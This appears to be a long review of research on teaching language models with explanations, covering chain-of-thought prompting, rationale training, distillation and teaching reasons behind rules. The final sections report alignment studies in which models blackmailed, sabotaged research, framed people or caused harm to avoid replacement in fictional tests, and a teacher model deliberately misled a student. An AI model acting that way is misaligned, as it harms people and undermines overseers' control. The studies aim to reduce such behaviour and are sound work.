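Here q is the new question, and C contains m examples, each with a question, an explanation and an answer. The sum runs over every explanation e that the model could write for the new question. Computing that sum is impractical, so the model instead writes one likely explanation and gives the answer that follows.

Whoever writes the prompt must choose the examples, who explains them, and whether each explanation comes before or after its answer. If the explanations come after the answers, the model also answers before it explains, but it can still learn from the explanations in the examples.

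### Early results

In 2022 Ye and Durrett tested whether explanations in the prompt improve accuracy. They used 250 questions each from their synthetic dataset, adversarial HotpotQA and E-SNLI. Each prompt held roughly as many examples as would fit, from 6 to 32. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of prompt without explanations.

| Model | Synthetic, before answer | Synthetic, after | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | E-SNLI, before | E-SNLI, after |
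|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.9 | −0.3 | +2.9 | −6.4 | −4.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 | +1.8 | +5.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 | −1.2 | +5.0 | −1.7 | −15.0 | +2.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 | +9.1 | +4.7 | −0.5 | +6.5 | +0.3 |

Explanations either helped the first three models a little or hurt them. Only text-davinci-002 improved on all three datasets when it explained before answering, and its accuracy on the synthetic questions rose from 72.0 to 86.9 percent. The HotpotQA gains are uncertain, because accuracy there varied by 4 to 7 points depending on which examples were in the prompt.

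On the synthetic questions, text-davinci-002 gained 9.1 points even when it answered before explaining, so most of its improvement there apparently came from reading the explanations in the examples. On the other two datasets, it gained only when it explained before answering.

Ye and Durrett could not explain why this model was different, because OpenAI had not published how it was trained. Earlier studies had reported larger gains, but those were on tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding integers.

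### What a model takes from the examples

Ye, Iyer and colleagues damaged the explanations in the prompt to find out which parts matter. In one task, the model joins the last letters of two words, so "Bill Gates" gives "ls". A damaged example might give the last letters as "y" and "e" and the answer as "ye". The other task below is GSM8K, the school word problems. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

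| Explanations in the prompt | GPT-3, letters | GPT-3, GSM8K | text-davinci-002, letters | text-davinci-002, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Correct | 59.0 | 26.0 | 100 | 57.5 |
| Wrong intermediate results | 53.0 | 17.0 | 99.5 | 16.5 |
| Taken from another example | 25.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 34.5 |
| Correct steps without the sentences around them | 15.0 | 19.5 | 100 | 45.5 |

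On the letter task, text-davinci-002 hardly needed correct examples. It learned the procedure from explanations with wrong letters and wrong answers, then carried it out correctly. On the word problems, the same kind of error cut its accuracy from 57.5 to 16.5 percent, which is lower than with no explanations. Errors in explanations seem to do less harm when the model can easily perform each step itself.

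Models could also combine information from incomplete explanations. Some examples had explanations that left out the last letters, and others had explanations that left out the joined result. GPT-3 scored 16.0 percent with only the first kind and 49.5 percent with only the second, but 56.5 percent with a mixture, close to its score with complete explanations.

### Choosing examples and explanations

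This suggests choosing examples that resemble the new question but differ from one another. Ye and colleagues add examples one at a time, each time taking the candidate qⱼ with the highest value of

λ · S(q, qⱼ) − (1 − λ) · max S(qⱼ, qᵢ)

where S measures similarity, the maximum runs over the examples qᵢ already chosen, and λ balances the two goals. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the prompt already contains one example. A candidate with similarity 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to that example scores −0.05. Another, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, scores 0.2 and wins, although it is less like the question.

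With eight random examples per prompt, code-davinci-002 averaged 71.3 percent across GSM8K, E-SNLI and ECQA (a set of common-sense questions). The average rose to 72.8 percent with the eight most similar examples and to 74.7 percent with eight chosen for both similarity and variety. Choosing for variety alone did not work as well.

The explanations can also be chosen while the examples stay fixed. Ye and Durrett (2023), in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that 16 random combinations of explanations for the same E-SNLI examples gave accuracies from 60.3 to 80.1 percent. They used unlabeled data to search for good combinations.

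1. Prompt the model with all the examples but one, and sample up to 40 explanations for the one left out. Keep those that lead to the right answer.
2. Do this for every example. Eight candidates for each of eight examples allow nearly 17 million combinations.
3. Use cheap scores for single explanations to find promising combinations.
4. Try these on 256 questions without known answers, and keep the combination that agrees most often with a majority vote over 48 random combinations.

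Replacing the original explanations with the selected ones raised accuracy from 75.2 to 82.8 percent on E-SNLI, from 77.0 to 83.0 on ECQA and from 62.6 to 66.0 on GSM8K, but only from 71.3 to 71.6 on StrategyQA. Explanations selected on GSM8K also helped on other sets of arithmetic problems. Not all of the selected explanations looked better or more plausible to people. The search selects explanations for their effect on the learner, and some may be selected because they work well alongside the others in the prompt.

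### Which tasks benefit

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Each compared a prompt that asks for a chain of thought with one that asks for a direct answer. A chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with a chain of thought and 56.1 percent without.

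Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or response. Much of the benefit came from carrying out calculations, which an external solver does even better, as SatLM also found.

The model code-davinci-002 solved 30.9 percent of the GSM8K problems with only an instruction to reason step by step, and 62.6 percent with explained examples. Later models did about as well with only the instruction as with worked examples. Developers had by then trained models to write chains of thought, so the models probably had less to learn from the examples.

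### Whose explanations help

In August 2026, Dhaini and colleagues compared explanations written by people, by the model under test, and by two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Each prompt had six examples that the model under test had got wrong without help. Only ECQA and E-SNLI came with human explanations. The other benchmarks were GSM8K, SNARKS (spotting sarcasm), Boolean expressions, and judgements about what caused an event in a story. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. The last column is for a prompt with no examples that told the model to think step by step.

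| Benchmark | Examples without explanations | Own | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| E-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| SNARKS | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
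| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

Explanations from GPT-4o-mini gave the best average, 77.0 percent, compared with 70.6 percent with the model's own explanations and 68.6 percent without explanations. The large gains were on SNARKS (21.4 points) and Boolean expressions (22.9 points), but an instruction to think step by step accounted for 16.5 and 13.5 of those points. Much of what looks like teaching may therefore come from getting the model to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, the instruction alone beat every set of examples with explanations.

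Human explanations made almost no difference on E-SNLI and lowered accuracy slightly on ECQA. On E-SNLI, o3-mini's explanations cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 73.5 to 43.5 percent. Dhaini and colleagues had told o3-mini not to hint at the label, which may have left Llama unable to connect the explanation with the answer.

The gap between a model's own explanations and other models' explanations is also hard to interpret, because prompts with the model's own explanations used a different instruction, which asked for the answer before the explanation. Some of the gap may come from this difference in order.

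An explanation usually has to fit its example. Replacing each explanation with a random one from the same benchmark lowered average accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on who or what had written the explanations. Using explanations from a different benchmark lowered it by 7.5 points. There were exceptions, such as SNARKS, where shuffling the model's own explanations raised accuracy by 6 points.

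### Explaining the new question itself

A teacher can also explain the exact question the learner has to answer. This is closer to giving a hint than a lesson, and the teacher's ability matters a great deal. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) gave a small model, Flan-T5-Large, explanations from the larger Flan-T5-XL on StrategyQA. The small model's accuracy rose from 58 percent with its own explanations to 63 percent with the larger model's. The small model's explanations made the larger one less accurate. Human explanations helped more than either model's.

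The teacher helped the student more when it chose which questions to explain. It estimated the student's confidence in the right answer with and without an explanation, and explained the questions where the difference was largest. If an explanation would raise confidence from 0.3 to 0.8 on one question and from 0.9 to 0.95 on another, it explained the first. The student reached 71 percent accuracy with explanations for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 63 percent when the teacher explained everything. However, the teacher had the correct answers when it made these choices. When it relied on its own answers and explained a fifth of the questions, the student's accuracy was at most 2 points higher than when the questions were chosen at random.

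Some of what the student learned carried over to questions the teacher had not explained. Examples with explanations by LLaMA-65B raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on new questions from 55 to 61.6 percent, while the same number of examples without explanations raised it to 59. When LLaMA-7B explained the examples itself, its accuracy fell as more examples were added. Attempts to tailor explanations to the student raised accuracy by about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

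A teacher model can also use these methods to mislead a student. When the teacher started with the questions where its explanations would do the most damage, the student's accuracy fell to chance after the teacher had explained 60 percent of the questions. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) also gave models explanations opposing the correct answer. On a set of Italian texts that tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, these explanations lowered average accuracy from 47 percent without explanations to between 20 and 34 percent. Explanations supporting the correct answer raised it to between 58 and 67 percent. The opposing explanations did not lower accuracy on questions about cause and effect.

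Zaninello and colleagues propose that a useful explanation is relevant to the question and supplies knowledge that the text leaves out. They report that measures of these two qualities correlate with accuracy. However, their explainers had access to the correct answer. One explainer raised average accuracy on E-SNLI from 50 to 95 percent, which suggests that its explanations revealed the answer even though the researchers had masked the labels.

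In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ran a similar test on five reasoning models with 100 medical calculations. They replaced each model's chain of thought with another model's, after a separate model removed any statement of the answer. Two models given the same chain agreed on the answer up to 66 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 percent. They also agreed on more wrong answers. The table shows accuracy by the source of the chain.

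| Model that answers | With its own chain (%) | With Nemotron 1.5B's (%) | With GPT-OSS-20B's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 24 | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43 | 24 | 43 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 30 | 40 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 41 | 34 | 44 |

A stronger model's reasoning helped the weaker models, but a weaker model's reasoning sometimes misled the stronger ones. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45 percent of questions correctly without a reasoning chain, and Nemotron's reasoning roughly halved that share.

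Training can also make explanations more persuasive without making them more correct. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on this task by reinforcement learning. Agreement among other models given its chains rose from 11 to 39 percent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. In a survey of 15 researchers, the chains that produced more agreement were also rated clearer, and the ratings were more closely related to agreement than to accuracy. This result is weak because the survey compared only four sources of chains, but it gives a teacher little reason to choose explanations by how clear they seem.

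### Does a faithful explanation teach better?

Dhaini and colleagues also selected examples by how faithful the model's own explanations were, using two automatic measures. The first is a composite score that averages the results of three checks. These test whether the explanation can be used to answer questions generated from it, whether the model changes its answer after reading a version that supports another option, and whether the model detects missing information when key words are removed. The second is a rewrite test, which edits the explanation as little as possible to support another option and counts the original as faithful if the model switches to that option. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing examples at random. The last column is calculated from the published results.

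| Explanations chosen | All six benchmarks | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful by composite score | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Most faithful by rewrite test | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Least faithful by composite score | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Least faithful by rewrite test | −4.1 | +2.8 |

These averages depend on a few extreme results. On GSM8K, choosing the explanations that the rewrite test rated most faithful raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 37 points and lowered Mistral's by 41. Without GSM8K, the explanations that did worst on the rewrite test were better for teaching than those that did best. Most of the 3.2-point loss in the last column comes from Llama 8B on ECQA.

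Choosing explanations also changes which questions appear in the prompt. Dhaini and colleagues found that, outside GSM8K, the questions selected by either measure raised accuracy by about 2 points even without the explanations. Adding the explanations raised it by another 0.4 points with the composite score and 2.0 with the rewrite test, compared with 3.0 with random selection.

Neither measure is likely to capture faithfulness. They disagreed on about half of the explanations, as they would if one were replaced by a coin toss. Both mainly test how reading an explanation affects the model, and a text invented after the fact could have the same effect. Dhaini and colleagues also had the model write the explanations for the correct answers after it had given wrong ones, so the explanations can't describe how it reached its own answers.

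A side experiment is closer to a real test because it used the original explanations, in which the models justified their wrong answers. Excluding GSM8K, the published differences imply an average accuracy of 66.2 percent with randomly selected explanations and 70.2 percent with those rated most faithful by the composite score. Selecting explanations by the rewrite test made almost no difference to accuracy. Selecting by the composite score may therefore help when the explanations are bad, but randomly chosen explanations of the correct answers did at least as well, at 70.9 percent.

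For teaching, it therefore seems more important that an explanation is relevant to its example and correct, especially in steps the learner could not get right alone. How much correctness matters depends on the learner, as the letter puzzles and word problems showed. A teacher with some spare questions can use them to measure an explanation's effect on the learner, as Ye and Durrett did in their search, without knowing how the explanation's author reached the answer.

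## Teaching with explanations as training data

An explanation in a prompt affects only the answers that follow it. Training on explanations changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts. People can mark the inputs a model should ignore, or write reasons for it to predict along with the labels. A model can also learn from its own reasoning, a stronger model's reasoning, or rewards for individual reasoning steps.

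### When an explanation has something to teach

Hase and Bansal describe ordinary training as a search for the weights θ that maximise

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the labels, and p(θ) for how plausible the weights are before training. The three roles they give explanations fit this formula, with targets belonging to Y, inputs to X and priors to p(θ). In each role an explanation can help only if it carries information about the task that the learner could not get as easily from the labels.

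They built an artificial task in which explanations do carry such information. Each input is a row of 20 numbers, and the label is 1 if one number occurs more often than another. The first two entries determine which numbers to compare. For example, one row begins with 962 and 1, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The code 962 stands for two pairs, 80 and 40, and 17 and 27. The 1 selects the first pair. The row contains two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1.

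The training data had 500 such codes, with only ten labelled rows for each. Without explanations, RoBERTa models stayed below 65 percent accuracy. A model that could look up the explanations of other training rows exceeded 95 percent. But with enough labelled rows per code, a model can infer the pairs without explanations.

The same lookup method did not improve performance on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between things named in a sentence. Hase and Bansal suggest that these datasets lack at least one of the conditions that made the method work on the artificial task.

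### Marking what the model should ignore

Labels can also support the wrong rule, in which case adding more won't help. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) discusses a dataset of pneumonia patients in which those with asthma died less often than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A model trained on the outcomes learns that asthma lowers the risk. A doctor who marks asthma as a feature to ignore gives the model information that the outcomes don't contain.

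Ross builds such marks into the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n has label k and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that label. The last term is standard and keeps the weights small. The middle term is new. In it, Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's log probabilities change with feature j.

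Suppose a simple logistic model multiplies the asthma feature by −2 and gives a patient a 10 percent risk of dying. The derivative is then −1.6, so the middle term adds 2.56 λ₁ to the loss. Training can reduce this term by moving the weight from −2 towards zero, as long as other features predict the outcomes nearly as well.

The penalty shrinks gradients only for irrelevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for relevant features should be. The penalty is soft because the person marking the features may be mistaken. If nobody can say which features to ignore, Ross trains a series of models, each penalised for relying on the features that earlier ones used, and an expert chooses among them. Ross reports that models trained with these penalties can generalise to test data that differ from the training data.

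This form of teaching depends on faithfulness. Ross argues that if an explanation faithfully describes what a model does, constraining the explanation constrains the model. But gradients have their usual weakness here, because a model could be insensitive to tiny changes in the asthma feature and still give a different answer when asthma changes from present to absent.

### Predicting the reasons along with the label

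In 2018 Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to a large set of labeled sentence pairs. An obvious use is to train a model to produce both the label and the explanation, in the hope that learning to explain will improve its labels.

Hase and Bansal cite four studies from 2018 to 2020 that used written explanations as training targets. In all four, the models learned to write coherent explanations but did not get better at the task itself, which Hase and Bansal call "surprising and possibly concerning". Their condition suggests that this happened because the explanations gave the models little new information. Models that wrote an explanation before answering did not improve consistently either.

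### Learning from reasoning that reached the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write its own training explanations. Their method needs about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers.

1. Prompt the model with the worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
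3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep this too if it ends in the right answer, but delete the hint.
4. Train the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the newly trained model until accuracy stops rising.

The second step approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which training moves the weights is

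∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ)]

where r̂ᵢ is the reasoning written for question xᵢ. The factor 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is zero whenever the answer is wrong, so failed attempts contribute nothing. No part of the formula depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The table gives percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

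| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| On answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A version of GPT-3 thirty times as large, trained on answers alone, scored 73.0 percent on CommonsenseQA. Self-written reasoning improved performance but human explanations did not, possibly in part because of the quality of the human text. In one collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues found the same remark about rivers and valleys more than 400 times. In a small survey, people much preferred STaR's explanations to the human ones.

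### What the filter lets through

Suppose a training question is "Ana fills 2 boxes with 2 apples each. How many apples are there?" The known answer is 4, and the model makes three attempts.

| Reasoning | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There are 2 boxes with 2 apples in each, and 2 × 2 = 4. | 4 | kept |
| There are 2 boxes and 2 apples, and 2 + 2 = 4. | 4 | kept |
| There are 2 boxes with 2 apples in each, and 2 × 2 = 5. | 5 | discarded |

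The filter can keep a wrong method that happens to reach the right answer, and it discards a right method if a slip makes the answer wrong. If a model learned to add where it should multiply, it would answer 8 for the number of apples in 3 boxes of 5, when the right answer is 15. The next round would discard that attempt, so the wrong method can only spread through questions where it happens to give the right answer.

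Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer when the answer can be any number, but it often does when there are few options. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40. With five options, about 8 guesses will be right, making up 12 percent of the explanations the filter keeps. With two options, about 20 will be right, making up 25 percent. Zelikman and colleagues list filtering out bad reasoning on yes/no questions as an open problem.

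In one real case, the model had to say where a small dog is likely to be barking, given that a squirrel ran up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. The statement is true and the answer is right, but the statement doesn't support the answer. Sampling more varied attempts to get more training data also produced more bad reasoning that reached right answers. On addition problems, the written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

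*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated a different problem, which hints create. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for the same 935 mathematics problems under several conditions. In one it was given only the problem, and in the others it was also given the answer, with different instructions about what to do with it. The team kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer and trained a separate copy of the model on the reasoning from each condition. Before training, the model scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

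| How the model wrote its training chains | MATH-500 after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, told to reason towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, told to derive it before stating it | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, told to use it only as a final check | 93.7 |

On harder olympiad problems, the gap between the first two conditions grew from 16 points to 27. Hinted chains, which were written towards a known answer, more often stated that answer in the first fifth of the text, and the students learned to do the same. Students trained only on the hinted chains that stated the answer early scored 64.2 percent, while those trained on the other hinted chains scored 86.2 percent.

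In these results, how well an explanation teaches seems to depend on what its text demonstrates rather than on whether it is faithful. The worst chains do present as a derivation an answer the model had simply read. But the model had read the answer in all three hinted conditions, and changing the instructions removed most of the damage. A chain that begins from the answer demonstrates a method the student can't use when it doesn't know the answer.

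STaR's gain from hints is compatible with this. GPT-J, the model used in STaR, had far more room to improve than Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy did not rise even with unhinted chains. Lee and colleagues also found no penalty from hints on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, and STaR's clear gain on natural-language questions was on a multiple-choice test.

### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

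Distillation is older than reasoning models. Developers have trained small models on the output probabilities of larger ones since the mid-2010s, and in 2023 the chatbot Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. By 2025 the training texts included long chains of thought in which a model tries an approach, reconsiders it and backtracks.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent, above the 44.6 percent of OpenAI's o1-preview. Its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench rose from 48.9 to 57.0 percent. Adjusting fewer than 5 percent of the model's weights worked about as well as adjusting all of them, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was learning a pattern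 of reasoning more than new knowledge.

To find out what the student needed, the researchers took 4,618 correct reasoning chains written by another model, QwQ, damaged them in various ways, and trained the student on each version. The figures below are averages over four mathematics tests. The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but the student's four scores average 54.2.

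| Training chains | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced by steps from elsewhere | 44.5 |

False statements hurt the student's performance much less than shuffled steps did. AIME has only 30 questions, so individual results are noisy, but the averages for shuffled steps are clearly lower. Removing all the exploratory steps and leaving only the polished solution didn't help either, and the student scored 49.5 percent.

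### Wrong reasoning that still teaches

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the finding about wrong answers on a larger scale. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 chains of reasoning for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, producing 22,222 chains with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several models with 1.7 billion weights or more, those trained on the wrong-answer chains reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on the right-answer chains on mathematics tests. On science, coding and general questions, the two groups' average scores mostly differed by about a point.

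The students did not simply memorise the errors. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems themselves rose from 13.1 to 34.6 percent after training on wrong chains, and to 36.4 percent after training on right ones. The variety of problems also mattered little, since training on 500 problems worked as well as training on 16,000 when the total number of chains was about the same. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as splitting up a problem and sustaining a long derivation, which lets a model use what it already knows.

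In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the connection between the reasoning and the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. In a second dataset, they randomly swapped the search records so that each maze came with the record for a different maze.

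Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0 percent of new mazes. Adding correct search records to the training data raised this to 79.9 percent, and adding swapped records raised it to 83.3 percent. For models trained on cave-like mazes, the figures were 56.2 percent with correct records and 89.1 percent with swapped ones. The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search record, even when their paths were right. As the share of swapped records in the training data grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the training text matters more than meaning.

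These experiments are easy to overinterpret. In the mathematics studies, a chain counts as "wrong" if its final answer is wrong, though most of its steps may be right. Wrong chains also probably come from harder problems on average, which could offset some of the harm from their errors. When Li and colleagues replaced every digit, accuracy fell to 2.7 percent, so content does matter once enough of it is changed.

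The students had also learned a lot of mathematics before distillation. That fits Hase and Bansal's condition, because these students lacked a method, and a chain with an arithmetic error still demonstrates one. In the artificial task with number codes, by contrast, the only useful information in an explanation is which numbers to compare, so an explanation that named the wrong pair would be useless to the student.

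The maze models are also a special case because they had a tiny vocabulary and 500,000 training examples, all with correct paths. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, but on the same kind of task. Results are usually different when explanations are used in prompts. Dhaini and colleagues found that swapping explanations between examples in a prompt lowered average accuracy.

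Accuracy is also a narrow measure of what a student model learns. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a model before and after distillation on medical questions. On the 784 questions it answered correctly both times, the share of definite verdicts that a reasoning step contained an error rose from 22.1 percent before distillation to 37.5 percent after. Such a student may be more useful for getting answers but less useful to people who want to check them.

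Other researchers try to fit the chains to the student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a method that edits the student's own drafts using supplied evidence. A model matched to the student then chooses between the original and edited versions. The paper treats the chains only as teaching material and does not assume they reveal how any model reached its answer.

### Rewarding single steps

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so, like STaR's filter, it can accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. In the problem about Ana's apples, "2 × 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 4" both earn full reward, even though addition is the wrong method. A process reward model scores each step, so it can give the addition a low score, and training then favours multiplication.

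Without such scores, a model's search records can get worse while its answers improve. Valmeekam and colleagues took the model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes and trained it further, rewarding only correct paths. Its accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid search record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The model trained on the other type of maze kept almost all of its records valid, so the decline is not inevitable.

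Step rewards may not produce better answers. Valmeekam and colleagues read DeepSeek's own experiments with R1 as a hint that rewarding correct intermediate steps might even be counterproductive. Step scores also might not catch the hinted chains that Lee and colleagues studied, in which each step can look plausible even though the argument runs in the wrong direction.

### Teaching the reasons behind rules

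Developers also use explanations to teach models how to behave. A list of approved and forbidden actions cannot cover every situation, so developers hope that a model trained on the reasons for a rule will apply it correctly to new cases. But researchers have mostly measured how often models misbehave in particular tests.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the idea to the observation that strong reasoning models give safer answers when the prompt contains the policies. Including them every time makes prompts long, so the method trains the model to identify the relevant policy and reason about it without seeing it in the prompt. *STAR-1* (2025) offers an open version with policies for eight categories of harm and about 1,000 training examples,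 with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of training on actions with training on reasons. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, then trained it on different sets of responses. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.

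| Additional training | Harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Right actions in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15 |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million | about 1 |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19 |

The responses behind the 15 and 3 percent figures all show the right action, so the difference must come from something else in the text. Ethical reasoning is the obvious candidate, but the instructions that produced it also asked for openness, caution and deference to people. The final rewrite of the advice also changed more than the reasons. The reasons appeared in the visible response because the team had switched off the model's separate chain of thought.

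The result from the advice dataset is the more interesting one because the dataset differs so much from the test. In training, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself can act. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. They conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that combining the two works best, but do not claim to have ruled out harmful behaviour outside their tests.

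However, training can also generalise without explicitly teaching a model why to behave well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded traits such as honesty and caution in realistic conversations, which made up 5 percent of the training data. Their model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. A model rewarded for good behaviour only in conversations about health also did better on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Nobody has compared this approach directly with Anthropic's, so it's unclear which generalises further.

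### Reasons before demonstrations

One argument for teaching reasons is that demonstrations are ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

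They applied the same procedure to scenarios in which a model might cause harm to avoid being replaced. The documents explained, for example, how fear of termination can distort judgement. The table gives the rate of harmful behaviour in percent. The middle row is a baseline modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68 | 54 |
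| Demonstrations with chains of thought | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

With enough demonstrations, the baseline caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods came close to zero. In that case, the documents reduce the number of demonstrations needed but may not change the final result.

The same study tested whether adding reasons works better than adding rules. Starting from five rules, the team either added the values behind each rule or expanded the rules into many sub-rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons had the clearest advantage in reducing one failure, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with reasons and to 12 percent with sub-rules. These results support explaining rules, but they don't show that explanations can replace detailed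 rules.

A model can also learn to apply principles it has never seen. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles appear in the prompt. In head-to-head comparisons on following new principles, the trained models won 66.8 to 86.9 percent of the time against models that were only instructed to reflect in this way.

The main evidence against relying on documents comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used an invented trading company whose dispatcher can either follow a charter of seven rules or maximise profit. A model was trained first on documents about charter-following dispatchers, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour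 profit cut this to 13 percent.

Rules that appeared only in the documents also transferred weakly. In another experiment, the documents covered seven rules, but the later examples demonstrated only five. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The benefit shrank further when the documents described those two rules without demonstrating them.

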